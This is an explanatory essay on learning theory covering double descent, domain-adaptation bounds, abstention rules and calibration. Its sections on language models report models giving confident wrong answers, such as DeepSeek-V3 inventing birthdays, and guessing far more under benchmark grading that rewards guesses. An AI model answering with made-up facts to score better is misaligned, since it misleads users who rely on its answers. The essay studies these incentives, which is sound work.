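For a large sample of n points, the learner's mean squared error is about 1/180 + 1/(70n). That is 0.00570 for 100 points and 0.00556 for 10,000, and it never falls below 1/180. This minimum is systematic error, which comes from assuming that the pattern is a line. A learner that could also choose curves of the form ax² + bx + c would find the exact pattern from three points.

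### Networks that fit their training data exactly

A wider class can reduce the bias but tends to increase the variance, because its rules can fit the noise. Textbooks therefore described the error on new cases as falling and then rising in a U-shaped curve as the class grows, and advised choosing a class near the bottom of the curve. Large neural networks seem to be an exception, because they often fit every training example, including the noise, and still predict new cases well.

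In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) combined the two observations in a single curve. In one experiment they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a simple network in which training changes only the final weights. With few weights, the error on new images traced the usual U. It peaked when there were as many weights as training images, just enough to fit every one, and the network could not classify new digits at all. With still more weights the error fell again, ending lower than the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in ordinary two-layer networks and in averages of many decision trees.

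Their explanation is that when a network has barely enough weights to fit the data, almost no settings of those weights will fit, and the ones that do are large. With more weights, many settings fit, and training can find one with small weights, which gives a smoother curve. When they fitted ten points, the scaled size of the weights was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

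*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent is consistent with the division of error into bias, variance and noise, because the rise and fall is mostly in the variance. Mathematicians can show this exactly for linear regression. In one example, a learner has 100 noisy examples and predicts an outcome from p independent inputs that each follow a bell curve. Of the weights that fit the examples best, it chooses the smallest. The signal is the part of the outcome's variation that depends on the inputs.

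| Number of inputs | Variance, as a multiple of the noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 102 | 100 | 2% |
| 110 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

The variance rises sharply near 100 inputs and then falls below its earlier level. But the preference for small weights also shrinks the weights that should be large, so with 1,000 inputs the learner misses nine tenths of the signal. Whether more inputs help overall depends on how noisy the data are and how well small weights fit the true relationship. Double descent therefore doesn't mean larger models always generalise better.

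### Preferring simple rules without forbidding others

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this required a new theory of generalisation. He notes that double descent appeared in work by Manfred Opper and others as early as 1989. His main idea is the soft inductive bias, where a designer allows all the complicated rules in the class but makes the learner favour simpler ones when both fit the data.

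Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial that may use powers of x up to x^150, with a penalty that grows with the power. The learner picks a line when the data lie on one, uses higher powers when they follow an intricate curve, and can even fit pure noise exactly. Wilson also fitted curves to samples of various sizes from three functions. In every case, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15.

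The theory behind this is an older bound that resembles the one for a million rules. Before seeing any data, give each rule h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where n is the number of examples. If all the rules have equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) is just ln|H|. If the weights differ, the penalty for a rule depends on its own weight, however many other rules the class contains.

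Suppose a rule's weight halves with each extra bit of its compressed length, and a network has learned from ten million examples with yes-or-no answers. If the network compresses to a million bits, its error on new cases is probably at most 19 percentage points above its training error, however many parameters it has. A network that had memorised ten million random answers would need about ten million bits. The limit on the gap between the two errors would then be 59 points, so the bound would not guarantee better results than guessing.

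These bounds can be informative about real networks. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who studied a network with millions of weights that classifies small photographs. They showed, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate on new photographs of the same kind is at most 16.6 per cent.

It is less clear why bigger networks should be more biased towards simpler rules. Wilson argues that as networks grow, the weight settings that fit the data and whose output barely changes when the weights are nudged take up a larger share of all possible settings. Such settings tend to generalise well, and training is more likely to find them. He cites experiments in which networks whose weights were drawn at random until they fitted the data generalised about as well as networks trained in the ordinary way. But he calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question, and *Deep Learning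 Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that there is still no complete theory of double descent outside the models that mathematicians can solve.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a soft preference still has to suit the problem. They grant that a learner with a universal class can avoid underfitting, which means doing badly even on the training data. But it is guaranteed to avoid overfitting, which means doing much worse on new cases than on old ones, only if its preference suits the problem. A preference for low powers of x would be disastrous if the truth were "round x down to the nearest ten", even though that rule is easy to state. They conclude that theory can rule out overfitting or underfitting but apparently not both.

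Wilson's bound partly resolves this, because a user can calculate it after training. If her network fits the data and compresses well, she has a guarantee without having known in advance that the preference would suit the problem. She still can't tell beforehand whether a compressible network will fit her next problem. Wilson therefore seems right that existing theory can accommodate networks that fit everything, but as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, this doesn't explain why so many real problems have compressible solutions.

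### The assumption behind these guarantees

All of these guarantees assume that the examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same source. The proof about the million rules relies on the shared source when it gives a rule that is wrong about 5 per cent of new cases a 5 per cent chance of failing on each example. It relies on independence when it multiplies the chances of fitting each example to get the chance that a bad rule fits all 338.

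This assumption is the statistical form of Hume's uniformity principle. It specifies how unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Hume's version leaves open. Each kind of case stays as common as before, and the relation between a case and its correct answer doesn't change. The statistical version implies exchangeability, which Laplace's rule also assumes.

This version applies to one task at a time, so a sample of new cases can show that it is false. But learning theory doesn't prove it, because these theorems assume it. The theory also gives no basis for choosing between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", because both generalisations have zero error on emeralds examined before 2050.

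Without the assumption, errors can be far larger. The learner that fitted lines to y = x² was trained only on values of x between 0 and 1. At x = 3 its line gives 2.83, but the true value is 9. The squared error is about 38, nearly 7,000 times the average of 1/180 on the original range.

A learner that could choose quadratic curves would correctly predict 9, but its data wouldn't justify that prediction either. If y had followed x² up to x = 1 and stayed at 1 from then on, the data would have been the same, but the correct value at x = 3 would have been 1, and 9 would have been a much worse prediction than the line's 2.83.

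### A bound for a changed source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a learner can still expect after such a change. One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from one group of users and now has to work for somebody else. They call the old source of cases the source domain and the new one the target domain. For any rule in the class, they prove that

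target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ.

The source error is the rule's error on the old kind of case. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate in each domain, and the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. λ (lambda) is the lowest combined error across both domains that any single rule in the class achieves, so it is small if some rule works well in both.

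Suppose the loaves' ages are spread evenly from 1 to 10 days in the shop where the program misjudged 10 per cent of loaves because its cut-off was at day 5 instead of day 4. The baker then uses the program in a second shop, where half the loaves are four days old and the rest are spread evenly over the other ages. Cut-offs at day 4 and day 5 classify 10 per cent of loaves differently in the first shop and 50 per cent in the second. No other pair of cut-offs gives a bigger difference between the shops, so the divergence is 40 percentage points. The baker could have calculated this from the ages alone, and so foreseen the danger, without cutting a loaf open. The correct cut-off works in both shops, so λ is zero. The bound is 10 + 40 = 50 per cent, which is exactly the program's error in the second shop.

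In July, by contrast, bread goes mouldy on day 2. Suppose the program has the correct cut-off for winter, day 4, and the loaves' ages are spread evenly from 1 to 10 days in both seasons. The source error is zero, and so is the divergence, because the mix of ages hasn't changed. But even the best single cut-off misjudges two of the ten ages across the two seasons, so λ is 20 per cent. The program is wrong about 20 per cent of July loaves, those aged two and three days. λ accounts for all of this error, and the baker can't detect it until she opens some July loaves.

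*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that bounds like this one usually include a term that nobody can measure without some labelled cases from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the case that matters most in practice, which is reasonable for spam if users mostly agree about what spam is. But the old data can't confirm the assumption that one rule works in both places.

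Estimating the divergence requires no labels, but it does require a lot of data. A learner can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and if the classifier fails, that suggests the two kinds are similar. Ben-David and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, which depends on the VC dimension. Even for the bakery's cut-off rules, which have a VC dimension of 1, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is about 19 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled loaves from each shop, and about 2 points with a million from each.

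A wider class also makes the divergence larger, because it contains more pairs of rules that could disagree. In CoinRun, for example, the two possible goals never disagreed during training but often did afterwards. If a network is flexible enough to recognise which domain every case came from, the divergence can reach 100 per cent, and the bound then places no limit on the error in the target domain. The flexibility that Wilson recommends for a single source therefore weakens this guarantee when the source changes. Such a network may still do well in the target domain, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

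### Using data from the new source

If the mix of cases has changed but the correct answers haven't, a learner can reweight its old examples. In the second shop, four-day-old loaves are five times as common as before, so each one in the old data should count five times. Reweighting doesn't help with the line at x = 3, because there are no old examples near 3 to reweight. It also fails in July, when each age is as common as before but the correct answers have changed.

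For that kind of change, a learner needs labelled cases from the new source. Ben-David and colleagues studied learners that combine a few of these with many old cases by minimising a weighted average of the two errors. If the new cases have a share α (alpha) of the weight, this average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) × (divergence + λ). In the July example, giving the July loaves half the weight cuts the largest possible gap from 20 percentage points to 10. Giving them all the weight removes the gap, but the learner then has only a few loaves to learn from, so its estimation error may be large. On the real task of judging whether texts expressed positive or negative opinions, an intermediate weight did better than using only old cases, only new cases, or all cases weighted equally.

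A simple class of rules may need few new labels. For loaves aged 1 to 10 days, the baker has only eleven cut-offs to choose from. The first formula in this section gives (ln 11 + ln 20)/0.05, so she needs to open 108 July loaves to be 95 per cent confident that her rule's error in July is at most 5 per cent. In August she will have to decide whether to assume the July rule still applies or open more loaves.

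## Can a learner avoid error by declining to answer?

A baker who doesn't know whether the July rule still holds in August can also decline to say whether a loaf is mouldy. How often she should decline depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much she is willing to assume about bread.

### Believing truth and shunning error

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James distinguished two aims that can conflict, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!". A person who believes nothing never errs but misses every truth. James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. He thought that the weight people give each aim depends on their temperament, and he didn't think errors were so terrible.

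Isaac Levi turned the trade-off into a calculation in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). In a slightly simplified version of his account, an inquirer has a list of n possible answers, exactly one of them true, and decides which to rule out. She earns 1 point if the true answer is among those she keeps. She also earns q times the share of answers she rules out, because a narrower conclusion is more informative. Here q is a number between 0 and 1 that measures her boldness. Ruling out an answer that has probability p lowers her expected score by p and raises it by q/n, so she should rule out exactly the answers with probability below q/n.

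Suppose a baker thinks a loaf will turn mouldy on day 4 with probability 0.70, day 5 with 0.20, day 6 with 0.08 and day 7 with 0.02. Given the same evidence, her conclusion depends on her boldness, q. If q = 1, she rules out every day with a probability below 0.25 and concludes "day 4". If q = 0.5, the limit is 0.125 and she concludes "day 4 or day 5". If q = 0.05, the limit is 0.0125, so she rules out nothing and suspends judgment.

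### Chow's rule

Levi kept the aims of inquiry separate from the practical costs of acting on a wrong belief. The engineer C. K. Chow dealt with practical costs in 1957 and 1970, when he studied machines that read printed characters and could pass a doubtful one to a person. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a mistake cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If the machine's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing costs 1 − p on average. The machine should therefore answer only if 1 − p < c, or in other words if

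p > 1 − c.

Suppose a machine's confidence is 99 per cent for 60 per cent of the characters, 90 per cent for another 30 per cent, and 60 per cent for the rest, and that these figures are accurate. If it reads every character, it misreads 7.6 per cent of them. If c is 0.2, it reads a character only when its confidence is above 80 per cent, so it declines to read a tenth of the characters and misreads 4 per cent of the others. If c is 0.05, its confidence must be above 95 per cent, so it reads only 60 per cent of the characters and misreads 1 per cent of those.

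Under Chow's rule, a learner declines to answer only when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining, so the rule reduces errors but does not eliminate them. It also works only if the learner's confidence estimates are accurate, which the rule does not ensure.

### Answering only where every hypothesis agrees

Some learners never err at all, given one assumption. Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan described such a learner in 1988, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed it further in 2010. It works as follows:

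1. Keep every hypothesis in the class that fits all the data so far.
2. When a new case arrives, work out what each of these hypotheses predicts.
3. If they all agree, give that answer. Otherwise, decline.

If the data contain no mistakes and the true pattern is in the class, the truth is always among the hypotheses that remain, so a learner that answers only when they all agree is never wrong. No other learner with this guarantee can answer more questions, because when two remaining hypotheses disagree, either could be true, and any answer would be wrong under at least one of them.

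The three cut-offs that fit the bakery's six loaves give different results only for loaves aged four or five days, so the learner declines to answer for those and answers for the rest.

To see how often such a learner declines, suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "no" below an unknown threshold and "yes" at or above it. The learner sees 99 numbers, drawn uniformly at random, with their labels. Every threshold between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" fits the data, so the learner declines in that gap and answers everywhere else. Unless the threshold is very close to 0 or 1, the nearest example on each side is on average about 1/100 away, so the gap is about 0.02 wide and the learner declines on about 2 per cent of new cases. With 999 examples, it would decline on about 0.2 per cent.

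A learner that always answered, with its threshold in the middle of the gap, would be wrong about 0.5 per cent of the time. Under Chow's scoring, the learner that never errs does better only if the penalty for abstaining is less than a quarter of the penalty for a mistake.

With other classes, the learner can answer far less often. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of mushroom, and a learner knows that at most one kind is poisonous. After 338 harmless mushrooms, it can't exclude any kind it hasn't tried, so it declines on more than 99.9 per cent of new ones. A learner that called every mushroom safe would be wrong about at most one mushroom in a million. This class has a VC dimension of 1, the same as the class of thresholds. A class can therefore be easy to learn approximately even when a learner that must never be wrong has to decline almost every time.

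If the class contains every possible function, the functions that fit the data split evenly on every new case, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. A learner with no inductive bias can therefore avoid all error only by declining to answer every new case and repeating the labels it has already seen.

A bias allows the learner to answer, but the answers are reliable only if the bias is true. Suppose Russell's chicken considers only two hypotheses, that food comes every morning and that it never comes. After the first feeding only one hypothesis fits, so the chicken wrongly predicts food on the 101st morning, with no competing hypothesis to make it decline. To include the truth, we can add a hypothesis for each possible last feeding. On every morning after the first feeding, one of the remaining hypotheses then predicts no food, so the chicken declines to answer and never makes an error, but it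 also never predicts food.

The learner also depends on clean data, because one mislabelled example can eliminate the true hypothesis. El-Yaniv and Wiener later extended their approach to noisy data, but with a weaker guarantee. Wherever the learner answers, it will very probably agree with the best hypothesis in its class, which may itself be wrong.

### Why language models produce falsehoods

Language models have often answered when they should have declined. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

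Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The resulting base model gives every possible statement a probability, and training pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies in the source of the text. They show that this produces errors even if the text contains none.

They do so by comparing generating statements with classifying them. First they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then they set a test in which half the statements come from the source of the training text, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test, if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

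generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It takes the statements to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold, and is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the source. If δ were large, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's fit to its training text, so ordinary pretraining should keep it small.

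For example, suppose the source consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often, and the training text includes only 800 of them. Each person has 365 possible birthdays, so 1,000 statements are valid and 364,000 are errors. A base model gives each of the 800 birthdays it has seen a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over every date for the other 200 people, so each of those statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The test therefore counts the 200 missing birthdays as invalid. They make up a tenth of the test, so the classification error is 0.1. The difference δ is zero, and the bound is 0.2 − 0.003, or about 19.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9 per cent. It is not the full 20 per cent because a random date is occasionally right.

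The model could avoid all errors by talking only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has seen. But it would then mention them 100 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in the source, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. A base model can therefore avoid such errors only by departing from the frequencies it learns to match in pretraining.

### Facts that appear once

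Nobody knows how many facts the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method Alan Turing devised, which counts the things that have appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only bird of their species she saw, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

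This applies to arbitrary facts, which the model can't work out from other facts. The exact theorem subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for large bodies of text. The theorem also explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since texts mention them often.

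This argument doesn't explain every error. In a revised version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones usually appear many times in training text. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store lists of references. They similarly attribute letter-counting errors to the way models process text, in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that first spelled the word out letter by letter found the single D.

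These errors are inevitable only for base models, and later training can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that can't hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and declines everything else. Diagonal proofs that every model must hallucinate don't rule out such a system, because they either require an answer or count a refusal as a failure, as *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) does.

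OpenAI's page about the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. This is true, but the database system hardly goes beyond what people have put into it, much like the learner that allowed every possible function. A more useful model has to generalise and then select which of its generalisations to rely on.

### Grading that rewards guesses

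Kalai and colleagues blame grading for much of the error that remains after later training. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore carries no penalty, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

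Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. The deduction is 1 point if t is 50 per cent, 3 points if it is 75 per cent, and 9 points if it is 90 per cent. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with c = 1 − t. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and that some school examinations have used them. They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it, and applying it to the main tests instead of adding separate tests for hallucination.

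OpenAI illustrated the problem with results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model. But if a right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and declining scores 0, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model −4. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, because even the newer model was wrong more often than right when it answered.

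When Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the *Nature* paper, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent of the questions and got 16.0 per cent right. They then told it that only correct answers would earn credit. It declined 1.5 per cent, its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, and its error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. Declining had still lowered its accuracy, the usual score, which counts the few correct guesses and ignores the errors.

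They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models. Each model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they didn't. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent but raised the score with a 1-point penalty for mistakes from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the method, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, even though the questions stated the penalty.

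### Models on a test that penalises errors

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. Scores run from −100 to 100. The test has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. When it came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, and the best score was 13. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33, Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 and GPT-5.5 at 20. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's published results with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

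Some of this progress comes from answering more questions correctly and some from declining more often, and the April results show the difference. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, but BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 86 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Of the questions a model didn't get right, this rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. So GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37 per cent of all questions and declined only 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher, although its figures imply that it got only about 46 per cent right, with 20 per cent wrong and the other third declined.

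A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. The lowest rate in September was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 per cent, and its score of 43 implies that it was wrong on about 24 per cent of questions and declined 9 per cent. If each mistake lost 3 points, the same answers would score 67 − 72 = −5, slightly worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question. The model might have declined more often had it been told about such a penalty, but the GPT-5 generation of models didn't decline often enough when Kalai and colleagues tried this.

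### Objections to the explanation

In 2024, Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no real notion of truth, because a "fact" is anything the source of the training text might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia doesn't mention. The 2025 theorem avoids part of this problem, since anyone applying it can choose which statements count as errors. But it still assumes that all the training text is valid. Kalai and colleagues argue that mistakes in the text would only raise the error rate.

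Benchmarks also may not be the main reason models keep guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks reward guesses, but adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Automated judges, similarly, tend to favour long answers and can miss subtle errors. If developers train models on such ratings, changing how public leaderboards score answers would not remove this incentive to guess.

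The *Nature* experiment used finished models, so it shows that stating a penalty makes a cautious method look better than a reckless one, but not that developers would build different models if the main tests changed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be. A model that declines at the right times when a test states the penalty may still have to guess how much a mistake would matter to the person asking.

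These objections weaken the claim about why hallucination persists more than they weaken the mathematics. The arithmetic of guessing is beyond dispute, and the results for GPT-5-mini show that a model can answer very differently when told how it will be scored. No one knows how much hallucination would remain if everyone changed the scoring.

### Learning from valid examples alone

Base models face the further difficulty that their training text contains examples of what people write but no labelled examples of what is invalid. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out from valid examples alone. In his setting, a language is a set of strings. An opponent picks one language from a known list and shows the learner its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds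 if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

Gold proved that no learner can succeed for some quite simple lists. Let the strings be whole numbers, and let the possible languages be "all numbers from 0 up", "all numbers from −1 up", "all numbers from −2 up" and so on, plus "all whole numbers, positive and negative". The opponent defeats any learner like this:

1. Show 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up". It must do so eventually, or it would fail on that language.
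2. Show −1, then carry on upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up".
3. Show −2, and continue in the same way forever.

If the learner never guesses one of these languages, it fails on that language. If it guesses them all, the opponent ends up showing every whole number while the learner keeps changing its guess forever, so the learner fails on "all whole numbers". Labelled examples of invalid numbers would solve the problem. For example, if the language is "from −2 up", the learner will at some point see −3 marked as invalid.

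In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to produce new strings in the language, not identify it. The learner may make mistakes at first but must eventually stop making them. In the example this is easy, because a number larger than any so far is valid in every language on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for any countable list of infinite languages. A list is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

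Their method works through the list and favours narrow languages. At each step it considers the languages that contain every string shown so far, and marks one as critical if it is contained in all the earlier ones on the list that also fit. It then produces an unseen string from the last critical language it has examined. Every earlier language that doesn't contain all of the true one eventually fails to fit, because the opponent shows a string it lacks. From then on the true language is always critical, and any critical language later on the list is contained in it. Once the learner has also examined the list as far as the true language, every string it produces is valid. But it can't detect when it has reached that point, so it can never confirm that its latest string is valid.

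The method succeeds by being cautious, which limits the variety of its output. In the example, a learner that only counts upwards never produces a negative number, even if the language contains all of them. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas studied whether a learner can achieve breadth as well as validity, meaning that it can eventually produce every valid string it hasn't seen, and no invalid ones. They proved that for a large family of generators, including models that predict the next word, this is impossible whenever identifying the language is impossible.

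At each step, the strings the learner has seen and those it might produce together amount to a guess at the language, so Gold's opponent can use the same strategy. In the number example, if the lowest number so far is −3, a learner that might produce −4 risks an error, and one that can't produce it may be leaving out infinitely many valid numbers. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to cover all the valid ones.

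Later results have narrowed the conflict. Kalavasis and his co-authors, and independently Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, extended the impossibility result beyond that family of generators, but also found weaker kinds of breadth that learners can achieve in more cases. Kleinberg and Fan Wei (2025) asked what share of a language a learner can cover if it must eventually stop making errors. They first proved that it can always cover at least an eighth in the long run, then raised this to one half, the best possible guarantee.

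Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas also showed that a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth for any countable list of languages if its training data includes examples labelled invalid. People who mark a language model's errors during later training supply such examples, but only for statements that somebody has been able to check.

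## Can a learner's record show how reliable it will be?

Chow's rule for deciding when to answer works only if the learner's confidence is accurate. People can check this by comparing its stated probabilities with what happened. A learner is calibrated if the two agree, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the claims it rates as 80 per cent likely are true. If a learner could stay calibrated in every possible world, people could at least trust its stated probabilities.

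### An opponent who controls the weather

In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster, meaning one whose forecast depends only on the data so far, can stay calibrated whatever happens. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) gives a short proof, in which a forecaster states a probability of snow each day. Belot sorts the days into two groups, those with a forecast of at least 50 per cent and those with a lower one. If a group contains infinitely many days, a calibrated forecaster's average forecast in that group should get ever closer to the share of its days with snow.

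Suppose an opponent can work out each forecast in advance and makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. The share of snowy days is then 100 per cent among days with low forecasts and zero among the rest, so in each group the average forecast differs from that share by at least 50 percentage points. At least one of the groups goes on forever, and its gap never falls below 50 points.

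This is Putnam's diagonal method again. Used against Laplace's rule of succession, it produces a sequence in which it snows every other day. The average forecast approaches 1/2 and it snows on half the days, so the forecaster's overall record looks excellent. But it snows every time the forecast is below 1/2 and never when the forecast is 1/2.

Schervish showed that every forecaster is badly calibrated on uncountably many sequences. Belot strengthens this result with the two-player game he also uses against learners in general, in which the player who wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration can always win.

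### Choosing a forecast at random

The opponent's method requires knowing the forecast. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather, if the opponent must set each day's weather before the forecaster makes the random choice. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that randomising doesn't help if the opponent can see the result.

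*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) lists several simpler proofs. The idea can be shown with a forecaster who names a band of probabilities each day:

1. Divide the scale into ten bands: 0–10 per cent, 10–20 per cent, and so on.
2. For each band, look at the days on which it was the forecast. Call the band too snowy if more of them were snowy than its upper edge allows, and too dry if fewer were snowy than its lower edge requires. Record the excess or shortfall in days as the band's error.
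3. If some band has no error, forecast that band.
4. Otherwise, find a band that is too snowy directly below one that is too dry. Choose between them at random, giving each a probability proportional to the *other* band's error.

Step 4 always works, because the lowest band can't be too dry and the highest can't be too snowy, so somewhere in between the errors must switch from too snowy to too dry.

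Suppose it has snowed on 6 more days than forecast in the 20–30 per cent band and on 2 fewer days than forecast in the 30–40 per cent band. The forecaster chooses the lower band with probability 1/4 and the upper one with probability 3/4. If it snows, either the lower band's error grows by 0.7 or the upper band's error shrinks by 0.7. Apart from a small term of 0.7², the sum of the squared errors rises by 2 × 6 × 0.7 = 8.4 with probability 1/4 and falls by 2 × 2 × 0.7 = 2.8 with probability 3/4. These changes cancel on average, as do the corresponding changes if the day is dry.

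The sum of squares therefore grows by at most 1 per day on average, whatever the opponent does. After T days it averages at most T, so the ten errors together average at most √(10T) days. This limit is about 3.2 per cent of all days after 10,000 days and 0.3 per cent after a million. With narrower bands, the forecasts would be more precise but would take longer to become calibrated.

Gupta and Ramdas prove that in general the error can't shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of days. They also show that a forecaster who may give two nearby forecasts, and is judged by the closer one, can reach a rate of 1/T without randomising. Ignoring constants, the error after 10,000 days would then be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100.

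### Calibration without knowledge

The forecaster in this example passes the test without knowing anything about weather. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that one can see this as a negative result, because an uninformed meteorologist can imitate an expert. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands anything.

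Even without an opponent, a calibrated forecaster can be inaccurate. In a town where it snows on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who correctly says 0 or 100 per cent each day is also calibrated and has no error. If it snows on alternate days, someone who always says "50 per cent" is calibrated over the whole winter but is 50 points too low on every snowy day and 50 points too high on every dry one.

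### Bayesian certainty

Bayesian learners have no doubts about their own calibration. Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, even though, as Belot showed, each of them fails on most sequences in the sense of his game. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this is a fault in Bayesianism as a theory of rationality, because it makes arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

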